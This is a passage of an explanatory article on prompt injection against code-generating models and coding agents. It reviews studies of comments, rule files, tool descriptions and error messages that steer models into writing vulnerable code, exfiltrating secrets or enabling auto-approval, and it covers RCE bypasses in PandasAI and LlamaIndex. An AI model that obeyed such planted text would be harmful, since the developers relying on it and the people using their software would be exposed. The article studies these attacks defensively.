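# Prompt injection attacks on code-generating language models and the limits of testing them

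## How code-generating models take instructions, and how their code is tested

Prompt injection is an attack on software built around a language model. The attacker writes text that reaches the model as input and makes it follow instructions that its user or developer did not intend. When the model writes code, the attack can produce a program with a security hole or run commands on the victim's machine.

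Programmers use code-generating models to finish a half-written function, answer questions about a project or carry out whole tasks. A model's context is all the text it receives before it produces its next output, and the developer has usually written only part of it. *Hidden in the Comments* (Munir, Quinzan and Roberts, 2026) lists open files, imported modules, pasted snippets and comments among the usual contents, and notes that much of this may come from untrusted sources.

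Suppose a developer is building an online shop in Python and has started a web handler, the function a server runs when a browser requests a particular address. The handler should take an order number from the address and return that order's details. The file imports a helper module from a public package, and a stranger has left a comment in that module with an instruction to paste the order number directly into the text of the database query. The developer asks a code-generating model to finish the handler. Pasting the number takes less code than the safe method and works for every honest customer, but it also allows SQL injection, in which a visitor enters a fragment of SQL, the language of database queries, in place of the number and the database runs it.

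The developer sees the request, the unfinished function and then a finished one that returns the right order. Many developers would never open the helper module. The stranger sees a published package but nothing of the shop. The model receives the request, the function and the comment together as one continuous text. A colleague who reviews the change sees a working handler, but would have to read the helper module too to see why it uses such an odd query.

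### From context to code

Software splits the context into tokens, which are short strings such as a word, part of a word or a bracket, and replaces each token with a list of numbers called an embedding. The model uses the whole sequence to compute a score for every token in its vocabulary. A sampling step turns the scores into probabilities and picks one token. The software appends that token to the sequence, and the computation starts again. A thirty-line handler may take a few hundred rounds.

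A setting called temperature controls how random the choice of token is. The probability of a token is proportional to exp(score / T), where T is the temperature. Suppose the token that begins the safe query scores two points higher than the token that begins the unsafe one. At a temperature of 1 the safe token is about 7 times as likely, at 0.5 about 55 times, and at 2 less than 3 times. At temperature 0 the software always takes the highest-scoring token, which researchers call greedy decoding. The model computes the scores from a sequence that includes the stranger's comment, so the comment can raise the unsafe token's score above the safe token's.

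### One channel for instructions and data

Chat models receive some marking of who wrote each part of their input. OpenAI's (2025) guide to the message format of its open-weight gpt-oss models describes five roles: system, developer, user, assistant and tool. For each message, the software writes an opening marker, the name of the role, a second marker, the content and a closing marker, and it joins all the messages into one token sequence. Where instructions conflict, system messages rank highest and tool messages lowest. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes a similar ranking as a chain of command, in which every instruction has an authority level and the model is instructed to prioritise accordingly. The model learns this ranking in training, but the format does not force the model to follow it. In the shop example, the markers may not separate the request from the imported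 comment, since both can arrive in the same user message.

An ordinary model gives a token the same embedding wherever it occurs (Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues, 2025, *ASIDE*). The model therefore has to infer from context whether to follow a piece of text as an instruction or only process it as data.

Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026) turn this observation into a formal limit in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*. Suppose an observer sees one of the model's internal representations and must guess whether it came from trusted or untrusted text, with both equally likely beforehand. The lowest possible error rate is ½(1 − TV), where TV is the total variation distance between the distributions of representations for the two kinds of text. TV is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they never overlap. At a TV of 0.9, the best guesser is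 still wrong 5% of the time. Bare token embeddings must overlap to some extent, because words like "the" and "should" appear in both instructions and data. Pant and colleagues assume, but do not prove, that representations also overlap in deeper layers, where they reflect position and neighbouring text as well.

Their main theorem is that no mechanism inside such a shared pipeline can guarantee what they call Semantic-Faithful Control. This property requires decisions, such as whether to refuse or to call a tool, to stay the same when untrusted text changes encoding but not meaning. It is narrower than safety from prompt injection, because a model that followed every planted instruction, in whatever encoding, would satisfy it. For the shop's handler, the step about recovering the origin of text matters more than the theorem, because the comment is in plain English. The theorem also does not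 cover some designs, such as systems in which an outside program decides whether a tool call may go ahead.

*Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) provides evidence on the deeper layers. The researchers wrapped identical web text in each of five role tags and trained a probe, a simple classifier, to identify the role from a model's internal activations. Since the text was the same under every tag, the probe could learn only the effect of the tags. They then ran it on a conversation about gardening between a user and gpt-oss-20b. For tokens from the model's own reasoning, the probe gave an average probability of 85% that they were reasoning. The figure was 83% with every tag removed and 85% with the whole conversation wrapped in user tags, so the result depended almost entirely on the style of the text. This was one conversation on one model, but Ye and colleagues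 report the same pattern in others. The probe's measure of role confusion also predicted attack success. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the success rate rose from 2% where the probe registered least confusion to 70% where it registered most.

Zverev and colleagues tried to mark the origin of text in its embeddings. They rotate the embedding of every data token by 90 degrees, so a word is represented differently as an instruction than as data. On the code portion of BIPIA, a standard set of injection tests, this reduced the average attack success rate from 15.3% to 8.8%. The method requires the surrounding software to identify which tokens are data. An email client can label every incoming message as data, but comments in a source file are harder to label, because developers write to-do comments for the model to act on and a stranger's comment looks the same.

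### Prompt injection and its neighbours

In September 2022, Riley Goodside showed that a sentence submitted to the model GPT-3 for translation could override the instruction to translate it. Willison (2022), in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, named the flaw after SQL injection, because in both cases a programmer joins trusted and untrusted strings. The phrase had already appeared on Twitter in May, the month in which Jonathan Cefalu of the company Preamble reported the flaw to OpenAI. A program can prevent SQL injection by sending the database the query and the customer's value separately, so that the value can never run as a command. Willison wanted the same separation for language models. Four days after the first post, Willison (2022), in *I don’t know how to solve prompt injection*, conceded that he had no reliable defence, and by April 2023 he thought this separation extremely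 difficult, if not impossible, to build on current architectures.

In *Not what you've signed up for*, Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) showed that an attacker can plant instructions in web pages, emails or code packages and wait for somebody else's application to retrieve them. They called this indirect prompt injection. Until then, most people had pictured an attacker who types into the model. In one demonstration, which closely resembles the shop example, a comment in a package steered the suggestions of GitHub Copilot, a code-completion tool, after the user had opened the package in an editor. The effect depended heavily on the surrounding context and was much weaker inside larger applications, and Copilot's rules for selecting context were proprietary.

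In direct prompt injection, the hostile text is in the user's own input. Usually the user is trying to override the developer's instructions, but Greshake and colleagues also describe victims who copy a snippet from a malicious website and paste it into the prompt.

In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, warns against relying on the comparison to SQL injection at all. Databases treat commands and values differently, whereas a language model only predicts the next token. David C prefers to think of the model as a confused deputy, a privileged program that someone with fewer privileges tricks into acting on their behalf. Engineers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but David C considers language models "inherently confusable" and advises designers to limit what a confused model can do.

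Jailbreaking, unlike prompt injection, targets the model's safety training. The attacker is the user, who wants output that the model's maker trained it to refuse. Willison (2024), in *Prompt injection and jailbreaking are not the same thing*, complained that people kept confusing the two. By his test, as quoted in maxime.sh's *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions*, an attack is prompt injection only if an application joins trusted and untrusted strings. Usage remains divided, and according to Pillar Security's *The terminology problem causing security teams real risks*, two widely used catalogues of AI attacks, from OWASP and MITRE, classify jailbreaking under prompt injection.

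The difference matters in practice for code. In *MaPPing Your Model*, Heibel and Lowd (2024) made seven models add flaws to their programs. They needed no jailbreak because the instructions they planted are reasonable in some settings. For instance, many legitimate programs fix the seed of a random number generator, but a program that generates secret keys must not. Safety training is unlikely to make a model refuse a request to fix a seed, or to join two strings in a shop's handler.

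Training-data poisoning happens earlier than prompt injection. The attacker slips material into the data a model learns from, and the resulting behaviour is stored in the model's parameters. The attacker whom Munir and colleagues study needs access only to a fragment of the context, not to training. If the shop's developer deletes the helper module, its comment can no longer influence the next completion, whereas a poisoned model would still produce the poisoned behaviour in every project that triggered it.

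### Completion tools, chat assistants and coding agents

Maloyan and Namiot (2026), in *Prompt Injection Attacks on Agentic Coding Assistants*, sort the tools into three generations. Completion tools, from 2020, suggest the next lines from the surrounding code. Chat assistants, from 2022, write code when asked in conversation. Coding agents, from 2024, also read files, run commands, browse the web and call other tools. Maloyan and Namiot list only poisoning and manipulated output as ways to attack completion tools, but the Copilot demonstration shows that this list is incomplete.

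An agent works in a loop, which OpenAI's format guide describes. The model ends a message with a marker that requests a tool call. A separate program runs the tool and appends the tool's output as a new message. The whole sequence, including the model's earlier reasoning, goes back into the model. When the agent fetches a web page while finishing the shop's handler, the page joins the developer's request and the stranger's comment in the same stream.

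What an attacker can gain depends on the tool, but an attack on any of them may leave a weakness in code that the developer keeps. The shop's unsafe query does no harm on the day it goes live, and it stays in the codebase until a visitor exploits it or somebody notices it.

Code can also do damage the first time it runs. An agent might write a throwaway script to reset the shop's test database, and a planted instruction might lead it to make the script reset the live database instead. Nobody reviews such a script because nobody intends to keep it.

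An unauthorised tool action may leave no trace in the project's code. Ye and colleagues gave an agent access to a command line and a local file of secrets, then asked it to summarise a web page containing an injection. They counted the attack as successful if the agent uploaded the file to a remote server. Even a flawless review of the shop's source code would not reveal such an upload.

### How researchers test generated code

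Studies of insecure code generally identify flaws by their class in the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a public catalogue that numbers types of software weakness. SQL injection, for example, is CWE-89. The classes overlap, and Munir and colleagues note that one insecure completion often falls under several.

Static analysis looks for weaknesses without running the code. Bandit, for example, scans Python code for risky constructions. Taint analysis follows data from where a visitor supplies it to where the program uses it, which in the shop means from the web address to the database query. Dynamic testing runs the code on chosen inputs and observes the result. A functional test would request a known order and check the reply, and the unsafe handler would pass. To expose the flaw, a tester would have to send a piece of query language in place of the order number. Heibel and Lowd count a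 general attack as successful only if the code contains the planted flaw and also passes the ordinary tests, since a user is then more likely to accept it.

Most experiments report an attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the attacker achieved the goal. Studies differ in what they count as an attempt and in what the goal is.

| Study | Attempts | What counts as a hit |
|---|---|---|
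| Munir and colleagues | One greedy completion for each of 700 unfinished web handlers, per model | Five detectors together find at least one weakness of medium severity or above, of any class |
| Heibel and Lowd, general flaws | Ten samples at temperature 1.0 for each of 164 programming tasks, per flaw and model | The planted flaw appears; a separate figure gives the share that also pass the tests |
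| Heibel and Lowd, specific flaws | One sample for each of 16 scenarios, per model | The scanner CodeQL or a manual check finds the one CWE class chosen for that scenario |
| Ye and colleagues, agent test | 100 attacks on an agent that summarises a web page | The agent uploads the secrets file |

An 80% in one row therefore means something different from an 80% in another. If a model ignored the comment in the shop's helper module but made an unrelated mistake of medium severity, Munir and colleagues would count a hit, while Heibel and Lowd's test for specific flaws would not. Munir and colleagues do not require the weakness to be exploitable in a running system either. Decoding settings also affect results. Greshake and colleagues ran their own test applications at temperature 0 to make results easier to reproduce, but a single greedy output is only one of many that a deployed tool might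 produce at a higher temperature.

### Two meanings of "static testing"

The phrase "static testing" is used for two largely unrelated practices. One is static analysis, which examines the generated code. The other is running a fixed attack set, the same list of known attacks, against every system. An adaptive attacker, by contrast, changes the attack in response to the defence and to earlier failures.

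In the shop example, static analysis would inspect the finished handler and might well flag the query. A scan that found nothing would clear, at most, the code it covered. To test the assistant with a fixed attack set, testers would plant a few hundred known comments in files like the developer's and count how often the assistant followed them. If it followed none, the test would show only that it resisted those comments in those wordings. Ye and colleagues cite work in which human testers and adaptive attacks came close to 100% success against models with near-perfect benchmark scores.

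Munir and colleagues combined the two practices in one experiment, giving every model the same 700 planted instructions and scoring the completions with detectors that never run the code. The attack success rate therefore includes the detectors' errors, both missed weaknesses and false alarms.

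## Where untrusted text gets in and generated code gets run

The stranger's comment reached the shop's developer through a module in a public package. A coding agent reads far more than imported modules, and a program may run the code it writes before anyone looks at it. An attacker can therefore exploit both the places where text enters the context and the programs that act on the model's output.

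### The ways in

The harness is the program around the model that builds its context, runs its tools and decides which actions to allow. Maloyan and Namiot sort attacks on coding assistants along three dimensions, the first of which is the delivery vector, or how an attack enters the harness. They list direct injection, indirect injection (from the repository, documentation or the web), and protocol-level attacks that use the connection between the agent and its tools.

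Many agents connect to tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard under which each tool comes with a description that the model reads before deciding whether to call it. A hostile publisher can write instructions into the description, or offer a harmless tool and change it after the user approves it. Instructions planted in a description are also indirect prompt injection, although Maloyan and Namiot classify them separately.

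| Entry point | Who can write there | When the model reads it |
|---|---|---|
| Rule files, such as AGENTS.md | Contributors to the repository, or whoever shared the file online | At the start, because the harness loads them automatically |
| README files and other documentation | Contributors and outside authors | When the agent opens them |
| Source files and package manifests | Contributors and package authors | When the agent or the editor opens them |
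| Issues and pull requests | On a public repository, almost anybody | When somebody asks the agent to deal with them |
| Web pages | Anybody who can publish or alter a page | After a search or a fetch |
| Skills, which are packaged instructions for one kind of task | The skill's publisher, or contributors to the repository | When the harness loads the skill |
| Tool descriptions | The tool's publisher | Before the agent calls any tool |
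| Tool output | Whoever controls the program or data behind the tool | After each call |

Most of these entry points require very little of an attacker. Maloyan and Namiot describe three levels of attacker. The weakest can only post content, such as an issue or a web page. A stronger one can publish tools or skills, and the strongest can also intercept network traffic. None of the three can edit the system prompt or access the user's machine except through the agent.

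The second dimension is the form of the hostile material. It includes images, audio, and code that a stranger has rewritten to change what the model suggests without changing how the code behaves. A filter that looks for instructions would find none in such code. The third dimension is how far an attack spreads. Some attacks end with the session, some leave a lasting change in the agent's settings or memory, and some copy themselves into other repositories.

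A catalogue like this shows what is possible but not how often it happens. Maloyan and Namiot compiled theirs from 78 studies without repeating any of the experiments, and they warn that published attacks may be a biased sample. Their counts are also inconsistent. They give 42 attack techniques in the abstract but 31 in the list of contributions, and 18 defences in one place but 12 in another. They report that 73% of tested platforms fail to enforce at least one trust boundary, such as the rule that an agent should treat a tool's response as data, but they rate only five platforms, and no whole number of platforms out of five equals 73%. The catalogue is more useful as a checklist for testing, since a test that never plants text in a tool description can't show how a system handles attacks placed there.

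### How the harness assembles the context

Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2026) describe two steps that come before a tool runs in *HarnessSecurity-Bench*. The harness assembles instructions, repository content, session history and tool definitions. After the model plans an action, the harness must authorise it.

During assembly, the harness also assigns each piece of text a role, which determines how much authority the model should give it. *Authority Is Not a String* (2026) distinguishes AGENTS.md, which loads automatically, from the README, which the agent reads on demand. According to *Workspace Topology as an Attack Vector in Agentic Coding Assistants* (2026), harnesses load files like AGENTS.md as system context, the highest rank in OpenAI's scheme. If the shop's developer had started from a stranger's template repository, the stranger's rule file could have entered the context with more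 authority than the developer's request.

Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, examined coding assistants that let users attach a file, folder, repository or web address. The software put the attachment in a separate message with the user's role, before the user's typed request. Command output returns in a tool message, which OpenAI ranks lowest. The same untrusted text can arrive at the top, middle or bottom of the ranking, depending on the file or channel that carried it.

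*How Agentic AI Coding Assistants Become the Attacker's Shell* (2026) warns that opening an untrusted repository may be enough to give an attacker control of the developer's machine, even if the developer types no prompt and has not turned on automatic approval.

Once untrusted text is in the context, the model can adapt the attack to the developer's program. Unit 42 simulated a developer who attached a file of scraped social media posts and asked for a program to analyse them. One post contained planted instructions. The assistant wrote the analysis and added a function, presented as a way to download more data, that fetched a command from the attacker's server and ran it. The planted text named no programming language and left the model to find a natural place for the function, so the attacker did not need to know what the developer was building. This was one staged session, so it gives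 no success rate.

### What acts on the output

The shop's agent could send its output to several places. A Python interpreter runs its test scripts, a shell runs its commands and a database runs its queries. A build system reads the package list the agent has edited, downloads the packages on it and may run their installation scripts. A reviewer reads the proposed change and is the only one who might ask why it is there, since the other recipients execute what they receive with whatever permissions they have.

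In *Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities*, Ma, Rong and colleagues (2026) come closest to a full count of these consumers. They collected 2,888 recorded vulnerabilities in 230 open-source components, and five security researchers searched them for attacks that require a language model as a step, finding 41.

| What the software did with the model's output | Vulnerabilities |
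|---|---|
| Executed it as code or as an expression | 20 |
| Ran it as a database query | 7 |
| Let it select a tool or supply the arguments for a privileged action | 7 |
| Displayed it unsafely, for example as part of a web page | 4 |
| Parsed it or dispatched it to another function | 3 |

Just over half of the 41 are rated critical. Flaws of this kind are rare among the flaws found in AI software, and most of the 2,888 were ordinary bugs that an attacker could exploit without any model. But the table reflects what people searched for and reported, and it has no row for the reviewer. If the shop's developer accepted the unsafe query and a visitor later exploited it, any record would describe ordinary SQL injection in a web shop, with no link to the comment in the helper module.

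A check, such as a prompt asking the user to approve a command, may stand between the model's output and whatever uses it. Zhu and colleagues looked for ten kinds of security mechanism in 40 coding agents, which makes 400 combinations. They confirmed the mechanism in 205, confirmed its absence in 83 and could not settle the other 112, a disproportionate share of which involved closed-source products. About half of the confirmed mechanisms are off until the user turns them on. The count of 205 also slightly overstates the protection, because one of the ten mechanisms is automatic approval, which removes a check.

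### Output that becomes input

Generated code gives an attacker two opportunities. The first comes when the code runs, because it has the privileges of the application or account running it. A script that the shop's agent writes to reset the test database can usually read every file the developer can, including saved passwords, unless a sandbox prevents it.

The second comes afterwards, when whatever the script prints returns to the context as tool output. This can include text the agent didn't write. A test of the order handler might print a customer's delivery note, an error message from an outside payment service or a warning from the stranger's package. *Authority Is Not a String* gives the example of a compromised test runner, which can inject text every time the agent runs the tests.

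Fu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *CARI*, measured how much this channel matters. They wrote one planted text for each of several harmful actions and delivered it to the agent, byte for byte the same, in three ways: in an existing debugging file, in a log relevant to the task, and in the diagnostic message returned when the agent used a service the attacker controlled. They made sure the model saw the text in every case. The table gives the attack success rates across three security-sensitive actions.

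| Where the text appeared | GPT-5.4-mini | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Debugging file | 8.9% | 2.2% |
| Log | 35.6% | 57.8% |
| Diagnostic message after the agent's own action | 93.3% | 97.8% |

A tester who had planted the text only in the file would have judged Claude Sonnet 4.5 close to immune. Fu and colleagues trace the problem to a mismatch of authority. A service is a legitimate source of information about its own state, but the agent turns its report into actions on the developer's machine, where the service should have no authority. Real error messages often include instructions to change a setting or a file permission, and the agent can't ignore them because it needs to read errors to repair a failing program.

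This is indirect prompt injection in the usual sense, because the text appears in a tool result, but Fu and colleagues call it "direct" because the attacker's service sends the text live. The comparison covers two models in one research harness. In separate tests on the commercial agents Codex and Claude Code, planted feedback succeeded in about 60% of trials.

If the agent does not comply the first time, a live service can also repeat its message at the next call or adapt it to what the agent has just done, whereas a file in a repository stays as the attacker left it.

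Files that an agent writes can later become input too. Fu and colleagues got a compromised agent to copy the planted text into a project file, where it influenced a fresh agent that had never contacted the hostile service. Maloyan and Namiot describe a flaw in GitHub Copilot, publicly recorded as CVE-2025-53773. Planted text in an issue or a comment could lead Copilot to turn on automatic approval in its own configuration file, after which it ran commands without asking. Microsoft patched the flaw in August 2025.

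### The LLMSmith audit

In October 2024, Liu, Deng and colleagues presented *Demystifying RCE Vulnerabilities in LLM-Integrated Apps*, the first systematic search for applications that unsafely run code written by a language model. In remote code execution (RCE), an attacker uses a network to make someone else's computer run code the attacker chose. The typical target was a website that answers questions about a spreadsheet. A visitor types a question, a model writes Python to answer it, and the site's server runs the Python and shows the result. The attacker is the visitor, so the injection is direct, and the machine at risk belongs to the site's operator.

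Most such sites rely on a framework, a library of ready-made parts for building applications on language models. The researchers' tool, LLMSmith, searched the source code of 11 frameworks. It started from functions that execute code, found the functions that call them, and worked backwards until it reached one that application developers use directly. This static analysis covered the frameworks' code, not code written by a model. The tool did not trace how data moves along each chain of calls, so the researchers checked the chains by hand. Of 51 chains, 44 could let arbitrary code run.

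Of the 20 vulnerabilities found, 19 allowed remote code execution and one allowed an attacker to read and write files. An attacker could trigger 17 of them with a prompt alone, and the other three through a loaded file or a request to the application's API. All 20 were in ten of the eleven frameworks. The other framework, Auto-GPT, ran each piece of code in a separate container, though other researchers had already found a way to escape it.

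To find out whether deployed applications inherited these flaws, the team searched GitHub for code that calls six of the vulnerable functions. The search returned 453 repositories, which yielded 24 working applications after the researchers discarded dead links and broken sites. They found another 27 in app directories and on social networks by searching for keywords typical of the first group. Before attacking an application, they checked that it ran code, because some models produced plausible output without running anything. They did this by asking for calculations that a model cannot do without running a program, such as the hash of a random string.

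The attacks succeeded against 17 of the 51 applications, with remote code execution in 16 and SQL injection in one. In 14 cases attackers could take control of the server, and in four of those they could get full administrator rights.

Liu, Deng and colleagues chose applications that looked vulnerable, so their success rate of one in three does not estimate how common the problem was. The rate also depended on how they had found the applications. Attacks succeeded on 14 of the 24 from GitHub, but only 3 of the 27 from the directories. The 34 failures are not evidence of good security either, since 13 of those applications were malfunctioning and 10 could not run code. Three others restricted what a visitor could ask, and two ran the code in the visitor's own browser, where it could not reach the server. The researchers could not explain the remaining six.

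The audit covered framework versions from 2023 and early 2024. LangChain and LlamaIndex, two of the most popular frameworks, have since added warnings to the functions that run code, but the pattern has persisted. In *Make Agent Defeat Agent* (2025), Liu, Zhang and colleagues criticised LLMSmith for false alarms and missed flaws, and tested running applications instead. Their tool varied its prompts until one reached a dangerous function. It found 34 previously unknown vulnerabilities in 14 of 20 popular open-source agents.

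*TaintP2X*, by He, Wang and colleagues, widened the search in 2026 to 4,772 open-source repositories, treating the model's output as untrusted input and tracing where it went. The tool reported 101 paths from a model to a sensitive operation, in 75 projects, and 74 of the paths ended in the execution of code or commands. When the paper appeared, developers had confirmed seven of the vulnerabilities and fixed five, so most of the 101 paths are only possible vulnerabilities. The tool also misses some vulnerabilities. In a trial, it found 27 of 35 known ones, compared with 17 for LLMSmith.

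### Why filtering the code failed in PandasAI

One of the vulnerable frameworks was PandasAI, a Python library that answers questions about tables of data by having a model write code and then running it. Its developers had been more careful than most, restricting which keywords and functions the generated code could use, but Liu, Deng and colleagues got past the restrictions.

NVIDIA's *How Code Execution Drives Key Risks in Agentic AI Systems* describes a later test of an internal analytics system that used the PandasAI library. The system checked each question's topic and preprocessed the question before the model wrote any code, and PandasAI then filtered the code for dangerous operations. NVIDIA's security testers wrote a question that got through every stage and led to remote code execution.

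The filter failed because it checked only what the code appeared to use. It allowed certain libraries, but those libraries import others, and the generated code could call the others' functions through the allowed ones. To block every such route, a filter would have to account for everything that each allowed library makes reachable while the program runs, and that changes whenever one of the libraries changes. LlamaIndex had the same problem. After its developers fixed the flaw that LLMSmith had found, Liu, Deng and colleagues bypassed the fix through a third-party library.

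An outside researcher publicly reported the problem in PandasAI in April 2023, and NVIDIA reported further issues in June 2024. The maintainers released a fix for the demonstrated attack in July and confirmed the fix on 20 November. Five days later, NVIDIA sent them a new demonstration that got past it. In February 2025, CERT/CC's *PandasAI interactive prompt function can be exploited to run arbitrary Python code* (2025) formally documented the vulnerability as CVE-2024-12366.

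The maintainers also had a language model check whether the code is safe, and added an optional extension that runs the code in a sandbox. NVIDIA thinks attackers could find more ways to bypass the model's check and recommends the sandbox.

A report submitted to the vulnerability database VulDB, *Sinaptik AI PandasAI >= 3.0.0 Code Injection (CWE-94)*, states that version 3 of PandasAI replaced the old filter with the sandbox but left the sandbox off by default. This is one submitter's account, but INCIBE's *CVE-2026-4998* (2026), an official record from March, lists a code injection flaw in the same function in versions up to 3.0.0 and notes that the vendor did not respond to the report. If the submitter is right, a default installation of version 3.0.0 has less protection between the model and the interpreter than the version that NVIDIA broke.

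## Experiments on models: injected instructions that make code vulnerable

PandasAI ran whatever code its model wrote, so a successful attack did damage immediately. The comment in the shop's helper module does its damage later, through code that the developer keeps. To study attacks of this kind, researchers usually put the hostile text into the model's context themselves, ask for code and check the output. This shows how a model responds to the text, but not how often such text would reach it.

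### Working code with a planted flaw

Heibel and Lowd ran an early experiment of this kind in 2024. They used the 164 problems of HumanEval, a standard set of small Python exercises with tests, and added fewer than 500 characters to each request, just before the description of the function. The added text was an instruction to include one of three flaws that fit into almost any program: a fixed random seed, a printout of details about the system, or a list that doubles in size at every call until the memory runs out. They ran each model on each task ten times per flaw and ten times without the added text, for a total of 6,560 programs per model. Heibel and Lowd discuss seven models, though their appendix lists nine. The table gives results for four of them.

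| Model | Passes tests, no added text | Passes tests, seed requested | Contains fixed seed | Passes tests, leak requested | Contains memory leak |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 87.9% | 88.3% | 98.6% | 80.9% | 100% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 83.9% | 79.0% | 99.9% | 70.7% | 99.3% |
| GPT-3.5 | 68.2% | 68.9% | 99.6% | 52.8% | 63.6% |
| Llama 3 8B | 53.5% | 43.8% | 91.5% | 32.1% | 97.6% |

GPT-4o's programs passed the tests as often with the request for a fixed seed as without it. If 88.3% of them passed and 98.6% contained the flaw, at least 86.9% did both. The tests check only the answer that a function returns, and a fixed seed rarely changes it. The memory leak was harder to add without breaking something, and GPT-3.5 often left out half of it. *Red Teaming Program Repair Agents* (2025), a later paper on agents that repair bugs, measures the overlap between correct and vulnerable code with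 *Correct ASR*, the share of correct patches that also contain a vulnerability.

Heibel and Lowd also tested flaws that apply to only one kind of program. For each of 16 scenarios, covering eight CWE classes including SQL injection, they had each model generate one program with the added text and one without. With the text, every model produced the chosen weakness in at least 12 scenarios, and GPT-4o did so in all 16. Without it, the models produced only a few of these weaknesses. With only one sample per scenario, the difference between 12 and 16 may be partly due to chance. Heibel and Lowd also did not check whether the programs in this part of the study worked.

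None of this needed a jailbreak, because the added text presented each weakness as an ordinary engineering choice. Munir and colleagues give a more recent example from July 2026, when DeepSeek-V4-Pro refused a direct request to let a user's input set administrator attributes, but wrote the code when the same aim appeared as a to-do comment in a file it was completing. They did not include this single example in their measurements.

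Heibel and Lowd's results show that greater programming skill did not protect models against malicious instructions. Their own conclusion is a little stronger: the models best at programming were also the best at following those instructions. GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 8B did comply less often on some flaws, but nearly all the other models complied almost every time, and Claude 3 Haiku, which ranked in the middle for programming, complied slightly more often than GPT-4o.

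### Ten models and 700 planted comments

In October 2026, Munir and colleagues published a larger test of ten open-weight models with 3 to 13 billion parameters. They wrote 700 unfinished web handlers in Flask, a Python framework, covering ten classes of weakness such as SQL injection, path traversal and unsafe deserialisation. Each handler contained a comment asking for insecure behaviour. For comparison, the models also completed 700 ordinary Python tasks with harmless instructions. The table shows how often the detectors found at least one weakness of medium severity or above.

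| Model | Type | Parameters | Ordinary tasks | Handlers with planted comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder | Base | 6.7B | 4.7% | 87.7% |
| DeepSeek-Coder | Tuned | 6.7B | 3.0% | 85.0% |
| Qwen2.5 | Base | 7B | 4.6% | 88.4% |
| Qwen2.5 | Tuned | 7B | 3.6% | 84.7% |
| Granite 4.0 H Micro | Base | 3B | 4.4% | 92.3% |
| Granite 4.0 H Micro | Tuned | 3B | 1.7% | 84.1% |
| StarCoderBase | Base | 7B | 3.6% | 77.4% |
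| StarCoder2 | Tuned | 3B | 5.1% | 88.6% |
| Granite Code | Tuned | 3B | 3.7% | 86.7% |
| CodeLlama | Tuned | 13B | 2.9% | 77.6% |

The figures in the right-hand column have margins of error of about three percentage points either way. Between 86% and 91% of the vulnerable completions contained a weakness that the detectors rated high or critical. Size did not visibly help, since a 3B model has the highest rate and the 13B model one of the lowest, but ten models are too few to be sure.

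The first six rows form three pairs, each consisting of a base model, trained only to continue text, and a tuned version with further training, usually to follow instructions. In all three pairs, the attack had a lower success rate on the tuned model, by 2.7, 3.7 and 8.1 points, so it works even without tuning. This is probably because base models learn from files in which the code below a comment usually does what the comment describes.

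Munir and colleagues go further and call the two groups equivalent. Failing to find a difference would not establish that, because a small study can easily miss one, so they set a margin of 10 points and tested whether the 90% confidence interval for the difference between the group averages (86.5% and 84.5%) fell inside it. The interval runs from −5.5 to +9.5 points, so the groups narrowly pass, but they would fail with a margin of 5. For the Granite pair alone, the interval runs from 5.3 to 11.0 points, which suggests tuning reduced the problem there, though not by much.

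The rates also depend on the detectors. One of the five detectors searches for hand-written patterns, which might match exactly the weaknesses that the comments request, so Munir and colleagues recalculated the results without it. The rate on the handlers fell to between 62% and 79% for eight models and to between 46% and 54% for StarCoderBase and CodeLlama, while the rate on ordinary tasks stayed between 2% and 5%. The rate on the handlers was still much higher, but removing one detector had lowered it by at least 23 points for StarCoderBase and CodeLlama. Much of the remaining rate depends on detections by Phi-3, a small language model, because the conventional scanners each flagged a third or less of the vulnerable completions.

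### Two conditions, two kinds of task

According to the table, the models produced vulnerable code 17 to 49 times as often in the handlers as in the ordinary tasks. This ratio doesn't isolate the effect of the planted comment, because the two sets of tasks also differ in other ways. In every handler, a visitor's input reaches a sensitive operation such as a database query, whereas most of the ordinary tasks offer little opportunity for a vulnerability. In the shop example, the order handler would be riskier than a function that sorts a list of prices even without the stranger's comment.

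Munir and colleagues acknowledge this and warn against treating the ratio as the effect of the instruction alone. A cleaner experiment would use two versions of each handler that differ only in the comment. They had no such pairs, and they expected their detectors to flag the surrounding code in both versions, which would have hidden part of the effect.

The missing baseline could change the ratio a great deal. Munir and colleagues cite an early study of GitHub Copilot in which about 40% of completions in security-relevant scenarios contained a weakness. If the Flask handlers had a similar rate without the planted comments, a rate of 85% with them would be about twice the baseline, rather than the twenty or thirty times suggested by the published comparison. The models differ, so this estimate is rough.

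*Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on LLM-Based Code Completion* (Jenko, Mündler and colleagues, 2024) makes a paired comparison of completions with and without an injected comment. In its threat model, the attacker controls what the editor sends to the model, for example through a malicious plug-in, and adds the same short comment to every request. The tasks cover 16 CWE classes in five languages, and each task can be completed securely or insecurely. GPT-3.5-Turbo-Instruct wrote vulnerable code in 22% of completions without the comment and 73% with it.

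This is better evidence that the added text causes the weakness, because the tasks are the same and the scanner looked only for the class of weakness that the attacker wanted. In a manual check, the scanner was 98% accurate. The attack barely affected the model's ability to write working code, and it also succeeded against GitHub Copilot. But the comments came from an automated search and mostly make no sense to people, so the result does not show what a plain English comment would do. An attacker who can install software on the developer's machine also has much more direct ways to cause harm.

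Another limitation is that the experiments did not separate the developer's request from the attacker's. Munir and colleagues told each model to complete the parts of the file marked by the comment, and only the comment described the intended behaviour. Nothing marked the instruction as someone else's, so a model could avoid the weakness only by judging the instruction unsafe. Heibel and Lowd also put their added text in the user's own message. In the shop example, the developer asks for a handler that returns an order and the stranger's comment is in another file, so a model could follow the developer and ignore the stranger.

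Both experiments are therefore a more direct measure of how readily models write insecure code on request than of whether they mistake who is making the request. The two are related in practice, because coding assistants pass project material to the model "with no author-origin differentiation" (*XOXO*, 2025). A model inside such an assistant may have no more information about who wrote the comment than the models in the experiments had. But it would normally also have the developer's separate request, and the experiments don't show how much difference that makes.

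### Hostile text in reference material

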